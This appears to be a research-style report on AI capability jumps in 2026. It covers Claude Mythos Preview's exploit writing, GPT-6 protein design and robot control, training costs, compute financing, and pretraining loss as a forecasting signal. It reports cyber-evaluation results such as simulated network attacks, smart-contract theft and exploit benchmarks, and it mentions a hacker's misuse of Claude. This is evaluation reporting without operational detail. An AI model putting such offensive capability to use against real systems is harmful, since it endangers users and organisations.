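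### Whether coding carried security with it

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities. They attribute the abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say make the model better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them.

Outsiders can't check this. The word "explicitly" also leaves open how much security work the model saw in its training text or practised among its coding tasks, and Anthropic describes its training data only in general terms. But the model's other scores fit the explanation. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an analysis on the Hugging Face forum, compares them with those of Opus 4.6:

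| Benchmark | What it tests | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Complex software tasks | 53.4% | 77.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 80.8% | 93.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Work on a command line | 65.4% | 82.0% |
| CyberGym | Reproducing known security flaws | 66.6% | 83.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions | 91.3% | 94.6% |

Mythos Preview failed about half as often as Opus 4.6 on the coding benchmarks SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, and on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. The two abilities therefore improved about equally, as one would expect if improving one also improved the other.

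The Firefox result looks far more abrupt, partly because an exploit takes many steps and counts only if all of them work, as in the formula pⁿ from the mirage argument. If Mythos Preview had made half as many mistakes at each step, a success rate of 1% would have risen to about 10%, the square root of the old rate. According to Understanding AI, the rate rose from under 1% to 72%, which would require mistakes to become about 14 times rarer.

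The 72% overstates the change, however. Most of the successful exploits used the same two flaws, so a model that had learned to exploit those two could succeed repeatedly. On a version of Firefox without those flaws, Mythos Preview mostly made only partial progress. The test also covered only one layer of Firefox's defences, and none of the exploits would have let a website take over a user's computer.

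Results differ on a broader test, the academic benchmark ExploitGym, which contains 898 known flaws in widely used software. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 exploited 15 of them (1.7%) in the intended way within two hours, and Mythos Preview exploited 157 (17%). Halving the mistakes at each step would by itself have raised the success rate from 1.7% to about 13%. This calculation is rough, because the flaws differ in difficulty and some may be impossible to exploit, but it suggests that most of the tenfold jump could come from the same general improvement that shows up in the coding scores.

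### A bend in the general trend

Anthropic also checked whether the model had departed from the trend in general ability. Its *System Card* (2026) uses the company's own version of the ECI, based on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The company drew one straight line through the scores of its best models up to a turning point and a second line from that point on. The second line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on which of the three previous models marked the turning point.

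The highest and lowest ratios both imply a jump equal to more than eight months of progress at the old rate, but over different lengths of time. The highest ratio, 4.3 times the old rate, comes from starting the second line at Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two months before it announced Mythos Preview. The lowest, 1.86 times, comes from starting the line at Opus 4.5, which came out in late November 2025, about four and a half months before the announcement.

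The duration depends partly on when Anthropic announced its models. From Opus 4.6 on, the second line has only two models, and if Anthropic had announced the newer one two months later, the ratio would have been about half as large. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of that model since 24 February, less than three weeks after Opus 4.6 came out.

The score is also uncertain, because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure a model at this level. Anthropic says that another reasonable selection of benchmarks could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. The company later placed the model 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead of it, which implies a slightly smaller jump. Opus 4.7, a less capable model that Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend.

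Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from earlier AI models. It didn't publish details of that research, saying they were sensitive. Mythos's size probably also contributed. An early draft of the announcement, obtained by Fortune, described it as a large model that needed a lot of compute, and Anthropic charged five times as much for it as for Opus 4.6.

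### Outside tests

According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level security puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, and was the first model to complete all 32, in three of its ten attempts.

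The number of steps completed showed a clear but moderate improvement, even though completing a whole attack was a new ability. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploits, into a single score, using a method similar to the one behind the ECI. On this score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

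The ExploitBench benchmark has 41 flaws in the JavaScript engine that Chrome uses. Mythos Preview achieved the most serious outcome on 21 of them. No other model did so under the same conditions. The only other model on the leaderboard to achieve that outcome ran with its developer's own software and did so on two flaws. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic and ran the Claude models themselves, but the benchmark's academic designers checked the results. Some sceptics had said that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI attributes this view partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and partly to easier benchmarks that could no longer separate the two.

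The evidence of a jump in finding flaws is weaker. 21 large organisations recorded serious flaws at a rate 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on them. The developers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead developer saw no sign that it was much better than the earlier tools.

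Epoch AI concluded that the jump was real for exploits but unclear for finding flaws, where the model's main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Anthropic's own figures support this. The 112 Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had found and Anthropic had earlier sent to Mozilla were all genuine.

### Other developers' models and earlier warnings

Cheng and colleagues expected models like Mythos Preview to become widely available between November 2026 and May 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench without the safeguards ordinary users face, compared with 78.5% for the company's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A perfect score should mean that Astra achieved the most serious outcome on all 41 flaws. OpenAI also judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's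 own safety framework.

OpenAI's Astra matched or passed Mythos Preview within five months, so the ability probably did not come from a lucky run or a peculiarity of Anthropic's training. Both companies were working hard on coding agents, which may have produced the ability in both models, although OpenAI may have trained Astra on security tasks after seeing what Mythos Preview could do.

There had been many signs that models were getting better at hacking. AISI had seen them go from struggling with beginners' security tasks to solving expert ones in two years. According to Understanding AI, models first became seriously useful to attackers in the autumn of 2025, and in February 2026 Bloomberg reported that a hacker had used Claude to steal millions of taxpayer and voter records from the Mexican government. Opus 4.6's two successes in Firefox showed that exploits were not wholly out of reach.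 It was also the first model to make any progress on the ExploitBench stages between triggering a flaw and completing an exploit.

One measure of security ability has followed a regular trend. In a simulation, Anthropic tests how much money its models could steal from smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency. The total doubled every 1.1 months on average before Opus 4.5 and has doubled every 0.7 months since. In the latest version of the test, Mythos Preview could take $35 million from the 12 contracts, about 75% more than the next-best model.

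The warnings gave no date. Someone who extended Epoch AI's trend line would have expected a model this good at exploits in about November 2026 instead of April, and people preparing to defend against it would have had seven months less than they expected. Anthropic had a shorter warning of its own when it noticed during training that the model was likely to be very capable. For the first time, it held a 24-hour safety review before letting its staff use an early version widely.

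### Protein design by GPT-6

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein can bind to. Drug researchers often want a small protein that binds to a chosen target in the body. For several years they have used specialised models such as RFdiffusion to design its shape.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reports that the company's general models can design proteins using reasoning and ordinary code. For one target protein, the model first proposed how its design might fit together with the target, then wrote and ran programs to explore suitable shapes and amino acids, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026).

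Onava, a protein company, made the designs and tested whether they bound to their targets:

| Experiment | Designs tested | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (10.9%) |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| Redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The first experiment is the hardest, because the designer starts without a protein that already binds. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, but specialised models then generated the amino-acid sequences and selected which candidates to test, so the 10.9% is the success rate of the combined system. The original RFdiffusion paper reported 19%, though the two figures come from separate experiments. Success also varied widely by target. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), lists 18 successes for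 one target and one for another.

The general models did better against specialised ones on computer tests. In MotifBench, models design proteins around a given structural feature. OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. When GPT-6.2 ranked mutations by their effect on a protein's stability, it scored 0.57, up from 0.41 for GPT-5.6. OpenAI warns that memorised answers may have affected some of these benchmarks. It also says that the models are weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, and that binding is only an early step towards a drug.

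"Intrinsic" here means that the model used no specialised biology model while designing, though its training by OpenAI may still have included biology. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang says that recent general models seem to have learned from large amounts of biological data, and argues that they predict from memory how proteins fold. This objection is stronger against tests on known proteins than against the laboratory results, since a model can't recall whether a new protein will bind.

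Protein design was also a known aim at OpenAI, which had already built a specialised protein model, GPT-4b micro, and found that larger versions improved predictably. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the generation before GPT-6, released to a few organisations in June, already excelled at running protein-design software. With GPT-6, a general model could now do the central design step without that software. Whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 to do this remains unclear.

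### Control of a humanoid robot

OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra as much better than earlier models at using a computer, and showed 3D models that Astra had made of a house and a car transmission. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that this made people wonder whether it could also control a robot. The week after the release, an OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and a set of brushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. By the fifth try, the result was remarkably good.

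Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), published on 25 November, describes a more systematic test. The benchmarking firm gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a tune on a toy piano, carrying a box to a shelf and loading a dishwasher. A model practised each task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

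GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Nearly half of Astra's successes came from the piano, the abacus and a conveyor-belt assembly task, on which it got full marks. Every model tested could walk the robot to a goal without knocking into a package. But in 90 attempts at the dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

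Simulated objects may be easier to handle than real ones, so tests on physical robots matter more. XDOF, a robot-infrastructure company, has general models operate a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra completed 19.6% of these attempts, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese report. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2%. It could also unfold a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

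Progress in robot control also sped up across a wider set of benchmarks. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many benchmarks into an index of how likely a system is to beat an older robot model. The best system's odds of doing so rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026, then more than ninefold in the next three months. Odds can exaggerate a change near the top of a scale, but a simpler measure also rose faster. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over the same year, then to 43% in the next three months. Two general language models now lead the index, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

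The first of these gains was probably a side effect. OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team five or six years earlier, and people tried Astra on robots only after they noticed how well it handled space and shapes. *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026), a Chinese commentary from 虎嗅网, reports that Anthropic's security testers, who had been trying Claude on a robot dog and on drones since August 2025, regard robot control as a spillover from general ability that needs no special training. But it also reports that OpenAI is rebuilding a humanoid robot laboratory, so the doubling between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra may be partly deliberate.

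### The contrast with mathematics

AI developers deliberately pursue mathematical ability. OpenAI trained o1 on maths problems and advertised new records in mathematics when it released GPT-6 Astra, and developers compete openly on mathematical benchmarks.

That did not make progress predictable at first. Forecasters in 2021 badly underestimated the next year's MATH score, and users still saw a jump on AIME when o1 came out. But people write many tests for an open target, at many levels of difficulty, and this gives forecasters a long series of results to extrapolate. By 2025 the median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right.

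Much the same is true of security. AISI, Anthropic and others had been testing every new model for years, and their expectations were off by months. But with robot control, the developer seems to have learned what its model could do from an experiment after the release.

### Which abilities were unexpected, and in what sense

The three meanings of "unexpected" separate these cases:

| Ability | Did the developer aim for it? | Did anyone predict it? | Did it appear suddenly? |
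|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software flaws | Not explicitly, but it aimed for coding | Yes, but for about seven months later | Yes for complete exploits, less so for single steps |
| Finding software flaws | Not explicitly, but it aimed for coding | Largely, since earlier models were good at it | Probably not |
| Protein design | OpenAI had earlier; unclear for GPT-6 | In part, from tests of GPT-5.6 Sol | Unclear |
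| Robot control | Probably not at first | Anthropic's testers expected some spillover | Yes |
| Mathematics | Yes | Badly in 2021, well by 2025 | Between some products, but smoothly with training compute |

Robot control comes closest to being unexpected in all three senses. The security case is more famous, but whether that ability was untargeted depends on how narrowly one defines the target. Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview to write exploits, but it did train the model to understand large programs, work alone for hours and repair faults. A person with those skills would already have most of what a capable hacker needs. A forecaster who considered only the abilities a company was aiming for would have missed exploits, even though they are among the first things to expect from a much better programmer.

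Of these abilities, protein design is the hardest to classify as a sudden jump or a steady improvement. The evidence is only a few weeks old, the strongest computer results come from a model that OpenAI has not released, and the main laboratory test relied partly on specialised tools. Comparing several generations of models on the same design task, without those tools, would show whether the ability jumped or rose steadily.

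## 2026: What the largest models cost and who pays

GPT-6 Astra, which people unexpectedly found could control robots, has the highest estimated training compute of any model so far. In December 2026, Our World in Data reported Epoch AI's estimate of about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is about 45 times the leaked figure for GPT-4 and four to five times what GPT-4.5 probably used, so Epoch AI seems to have been right when it forecast that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5.

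A larger training run may be missing from the record, because Epoch AI's database has no training compute figure for about half of its 1,102 notable models, including many of the newest leading ones. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google.

### Anthropic's statement about 10²⁶ FLOP

On 4 December Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that people overestimate the compute it takes to train Claude. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some of the most capable, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many took considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), McCandlish later confirmed that this includes reinforcement learning.

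The word "most" allows exceptions. In a comment on the same page, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. He considers a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for the first Fable 5. Mythos Preview's high price also suggests that it used more. The statement doesn't cover models that Anthropic has trained but not released. Nesov also suspects that Opus 4.8, a smaller model, learned partly from a larger one, whose training the statement may not count.

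机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report, says the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold matters because California and New York use it in their laws to define a frontier model. Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the line to 10²⁵. According to the report, Jared Kaplan attributes the low figures to better training methods, which have lately added more to ability than compute has. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay among the leaders without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, but it would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

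### The cost of one run

The usual cost formula converts these figures to dollars. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 35% utilisation it performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so GPT-6 Astra would have taken about 750 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $1.5 billion, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $160 million.

The lower figure fits what little Anthropic has said about its costs. According to a writer quoted in Willison (2025), the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but that future models would be much bigger.

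Both estimates depend heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | GPT-6 Astra | A model at 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.5 billion | $160 million |
| Rent 30% higher | $2.0 billion | $210 million |
| Newer Blackwell chips at $4 an hour | $1.2 billion | $130 million |
| 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | $0.75 billion | $80 million |
| A fifth of operations in reinforcement learning, at 10% utilisation | $2.3 billion | $240 million |

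By May 2026, chip rents had risen roughly 30% since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

OpenAI used Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips rather than H100s. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of them. 400,000 of these chips do about ten times the work of 100,000 H100s, based on the figures in *Musings on reported cost of compute* (2025), so each does the work of about 2.5 H100s. The run costs less on them than on H100s if they rent for less than $5 an hour each. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 of them would need about four months to reach 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a plausible length for a large run, which makes the compute estimate more believable.

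Precision affects cost because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. Most older chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and Nesov says Nvidia's next design, Rubin, works 4.4 times as fast. Both kinds of operation count equally toward a FLOP total, so two runs with the same total can differ in cost by a factor of two or more.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, raises the cost because the model has to write out its attempts one token at a time, and the chips spend more time waiting for data. The split in the table is invented, since neither company has published one, but even a modest share of reinforcement learning can raise the total cost by half.

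Training GPT-6 Astra probably cost more than $1 billion at rental prices, a level that Cottier and colleagues had projected for 2027. Their own method, which counts the hardware's lost value instead of rent, gives about half as much, perhaps $600 million to $750 million. Applying their growth rate to their GPT-4 estimate gives about $860 million for September 2026, which is a little high but close, given how uncertain the inputs are.

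The hardware costs far more than the training run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. Such a site holds roughly 400,000 Blackwell chips. A quarter of the site could train GPT-6 Astra, and that quarter would cost over $9 billion. GPT-4's hardware cost about $800 million. Somebody has to pay for the chips up front, although the owner can also use them for other runs and for customers.

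### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, gave outsiders their first detailed look at such a bill. These are its compute costs and revenue for 2026, as reported from the filing and a later amendment:

| Quarter | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue | Compute as a share of revenue |
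|---|---|---|---|
| First | $3.3 billion | $4.7 billion | 70% |
| Second | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion | 48% |
| Third | $9.9 billion | $17 billion | 58% |

The share rose in the third quarter partly because Anthropic ran short of compute. It bought about half of that quarter's compute on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*).

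Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the growth rate at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Tripling the budget in a year buys roughly four times the compute, because chips do about 30% more computation per dollar each year.

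Company spending has thus grown faster than the cost of the largest run, and most of the increase has gone to things other than that run. If GPT-6 Astra's final training run cost $1.5 billion, it would be 3% of OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for the year. Final runs were already a small share of research compute in 2024 and 2025, and the 3% is even lower because the $50 billion also covers serving users.

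### Research compared with serving customers

Anthropic spends more of its compute budget on research than on serving customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of the $8.9 billion spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts that portion at $2.4 billion, which would leave about $6.5 billion for research and other uses. Kahn also reports $9.7 billion of computing costs for research and development. This is more than the $8.9 billion reported for all compute, so it probably includes salaries and other research expenses.

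Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025. The cost of serving customers fell from about 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025 to 15 cents in the first half of 2026. The accounts for the two periods may not match exactly, but that can't explain such a large change. Selling access to a finished model is very profitable for Anthropic. Its financial risk comes from the cost of developing the next model and from commitments to buy compute years ahead.

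### How quickly a model has to earn its cost

A model loses its commercial advantage when rivals can offer the same ability for less. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. OpenAI took five months to match Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits. At the rate Epoch AI estimated, the price of a fixed ability would fall by about two-thirds in that time.

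A simple calculation gives an idea of how little time this leaves. Suppose a model earns E dollars a year at launch, after the cost of running it, and that its earnings fall 13-fold a year because customers buy the same amount at ever lower prices. Then the total it will ever earn is

E / ln(13) ≈ 0.39 × E

or less than five months' worth of its earnings at launch. To repay a $1.5 billion final run, the model would have to start out earning about $3.8 billion a year. If the final run was only a tenth of the research behind the model, as it was at OpenAI in 2024, the starting figure rises to about $38 billion a year.

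Customers don't buy the same amount, though. If their use grows g-fold a year while the price falls, the total becomes

E / (ln(13) − ln(g))

If use grows fivefold a year, the model earns in total about as much as it would in one year at its launch rate. With tenfold growth, it earns nearly four years' worth, and with 13-fold growth or more, its earnings don't fall. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes this as the Jevons paradox, in which something gets cheaper and people use so much more of it that their total spending rises.

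The 13-fold figure also applies to a fixed level of ability, while many customers want the best model available. A developer can keep its prices up by continuing to release better models, as Anthropic's accounts suggest it has done, but this requires continued spending on research. Anthropic also warns investors in its filing that competition could force it to cut prices.

### Why lenders may keep paying

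Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American data centres and chips in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan. Much of that debt was arranged before the company's revenue rose sharply in 2026, so it is a good test of whether investors will lend against future growth.

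The largest part is $34.5 billion for Google's TPU chips. A separate company borrows the money in stages, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The rent repays the lenders, who can have the chips sold if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

The interest rates reflect how risky the lenders think the loans are. The largest group of loans with Broadcom's protection carries 5.75% interest, while another $4.5 billion without it carries 8.5%. Broadcom's protection explains only part of the difference, because the unprotected lenders are also repaid last. They still lent, so the financing doesn't depend entirely on Broadcom.

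A similar arrangement pays for the buildings. Five projects have borrowed about $15.2 billion to construct 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. The data-centre company Fluidstack will rent the buildings and sublet the space to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, and later events support this. In October, Broadcom agreed to cover losses on a $63 billion lease, with money from Blackstone and several large banks.

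Anthropic also has plenty of cash. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

### Why the growth can't last

Anthropic has promised to spend far more than $131 billion. Kahn counts at least $475 billion in cloud contracts, and up to $750 billion if chip leases are included. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the total at $542 billion to $567 billion, and Mowshowitz puts it at roughly $800 billion. The totals depend on which leases and future options one includes. Some contracts run for as long as 20 years, so the annual payments are much smaller than these figures suggest.

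Anthropic owes much of this money whether or not anyone uses its models, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, its customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, or around 2% of Kahn's lower total. Anthropic can get out of some of its commitments. Its original agreement with SpaceX, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, let either side cancel with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's filing as quoted by Willison (2026). Such a right also lets SpaceX take the chips back when compute is scarce. The two companies have since expanded their deals to as much as $120.5 billion.

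The guarantees are also vulnerable to a general slump. If Anthropic alone failed, Broadcom could probably lease the chips to another company, but in a slump the chips would lose value just when Broadcom had to cover the losses. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic's compute, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it, so a fall in demand would hurt them in several ways at once.

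Over a longer period, the size of the economy becomes the limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. They have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its compute. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the world builds data centres.

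To sustain fourfold growth from then on, investment in AI hardware and buildings would have to more than double every year, or triple if chips improve only 30% a year. Epoch AI uses $1 trillion, almost 1% of the world's output, as a possible starting point for 2027. Tripling every year would raise that to $9 trillion in two years. In June 2026, Epoch AI already expected investment by the five largest American cloud and internet companies to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

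Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy. Otherwise compute growth has to slow, perhaps around 2029. Progress could still continue, because developers would keep their existing chips, replace them with better ones, and go on improving their methods. There is therefore good evidence that lenders will pay for the next year or two, but little can be inferred from it about 2030.

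### Investing without knowing what the model will do

A developer has to order compute a year or more before it knows what the resulting model can do. Suppose it commits $10 billion to a model with a 20% chance of a jump in ability that earns $40 billion before rivals catch up, and an 80% chance of an ordinary improvement that earns $5 billion. The average return is $12 billion, so the investment is worth making, even though it has an 80% chance of losing $5 billion.

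A company with a lot of cash can make such bets repeatedly until one pays off, but a company that has borrowed most of the money may go bankrupt first, even if its estimates were right. This risk also makes a forecast of abilities very valuable. With a perfect forecast, the developer would spend the $10 billion only when the jump was going to come. Its average profit would rise from $2 billion to $6 billion, so it should be willing to pay up to $4 billion for the forecast.

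In practice, a company can use the same chips for many purposes, so its investment depends less on the success of any one model. GPT-4.5 disappointed many people, but OpenAI could still use its hardware to train reasoning models and serve customers. Investors in compute are mostly betting that developers will find some profitable use for it.

An unexpected ability can delay the revenue meant to cover a model's cost, as it did when Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale.

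Ordering too little compute also has a cost. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that some players were "YOLO-ing", or gambling recklessly, and later said that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some of its rivals. taekim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, argues that Anthropic had underestimated demand and that this would hurt the company. The short-term contracts of the third quarter, for $5 billion of compute at a high price, suggest that this was right. If demand had grown more slowly, the same caution would have saved Anthropic money.

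Mowshowitz reads the filing as a bet on "closing the loop", or having AI models build their successors, which he sees as the core of Anthropic's business plan. The company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. If it succeeds, the same research budget could produce much more, and today's commitments might look small. Lenders can't use a scaling law to predict when that will happen, and Anthropic has to pay rent in the meantime.

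## Late 2026: Forecasting the next generation

Anthropic and OpenAI committed very large sums to compute in 2026 before they knew what their next models could do. Late in the year, both companies published the pretraining loss of successive models, which developers rarely share. Outsiders could then compare each model's loss, the quantity developers forecast best, with its abilities.

### The published losses

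On 22 November, Pachocki published the losses of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. The company had measured each model right after pretraining, on a fixed set of its own code. On 4 December, Kaplan replied with Anthropic's curve for Claude.

Two news summaries, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), give figures for several OpenAI models. Here they stand beside two capability scores, one from Anthropic's own version of the ECI and one from Epoch AI's:

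| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | – | 113 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | – | 126 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |

GPT-3.5's loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7. OpenAI reports that a later model with a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The company expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but the summary doesn't include any examples.

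Anthropic measured loss on its own data and in its own units. Kaplan therefore says only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026).

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute in place of dates. Without compute figures, outsiders can't fit a scaling law to the points or work out how much of the faster fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

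### How closely loss tracked ability

From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, loss fell and the capability score rose, as expected. That relationship did not hold between GPT-4o and o3, which differ mainly in reinforcement learning. Their loss is almost the same, but they are 22 points apart on Anthropic's index and 18 points apart on Epoch AI's. Even the smaller gap is more than a year of progress at the recent pace.

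Ranking models by loss can also put them in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 predicts code better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on Anthropic's index. Anthropic also found that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. The widest gap may be between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, which came out 14 months apart. Mowshowitz notes that their losses are similar, but Epoch AI scores them at 138 and 159.

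Since February 2026 the mismatch has run the other way. OpenAI's loss began to fall seven times faster, but its best ECI score rose only about a third faster. The score rose from 150 to 156 in the six months before GPT-5.3 Codex came out in February, and to 166 in the seven months after. These rates depend on the scores of three models, each with a margin of error of a few points, and the index may be slow to reflect progress when few benchmarks are hard enough. Still, nobody could have calculated the ECI's new slope from the new slope of the loss curve.

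Loss is more useful for forecasting when combined with a model's release date. Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open reasoning models on text that appeared after their training, then predicted each model's ECI from its loss and release date. Together, the two predictors accounted for 90% of the variation in ECI. Among models with equal loss, ECI rose 6.9 points with each later year of release, while the ECI of the best open models rose 13.3 points a year.

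At that rate, o3 should have scored about 6 points more than GPT-4o, which came out 11 months earlier, but the actual gap was three times as large. All of Ivanov's models were reasoning models, so his rate includes later improvements to reinforcement learning but not the jump when developers first adopted it.

### Whether to limit pretraining by loss

Pachocki published the losses to support a proposal that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A developer would pass a limit only after its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a certain milestone.

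Pachocki sees pretraining as the main source of a model's intelligence, so he wants developers to watch how pretraining progresses. A limit on loss also has an advantage over a limit on compute. If training methods become three times as efficient every year, a company that stays under a fixed compute limit can still train much better models each year. Under a fixed loss limit, better methods only let it reach the same loss with less compute. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus similarly argues that much of the speed-up in AI research seems to come from more efficient use of compute.

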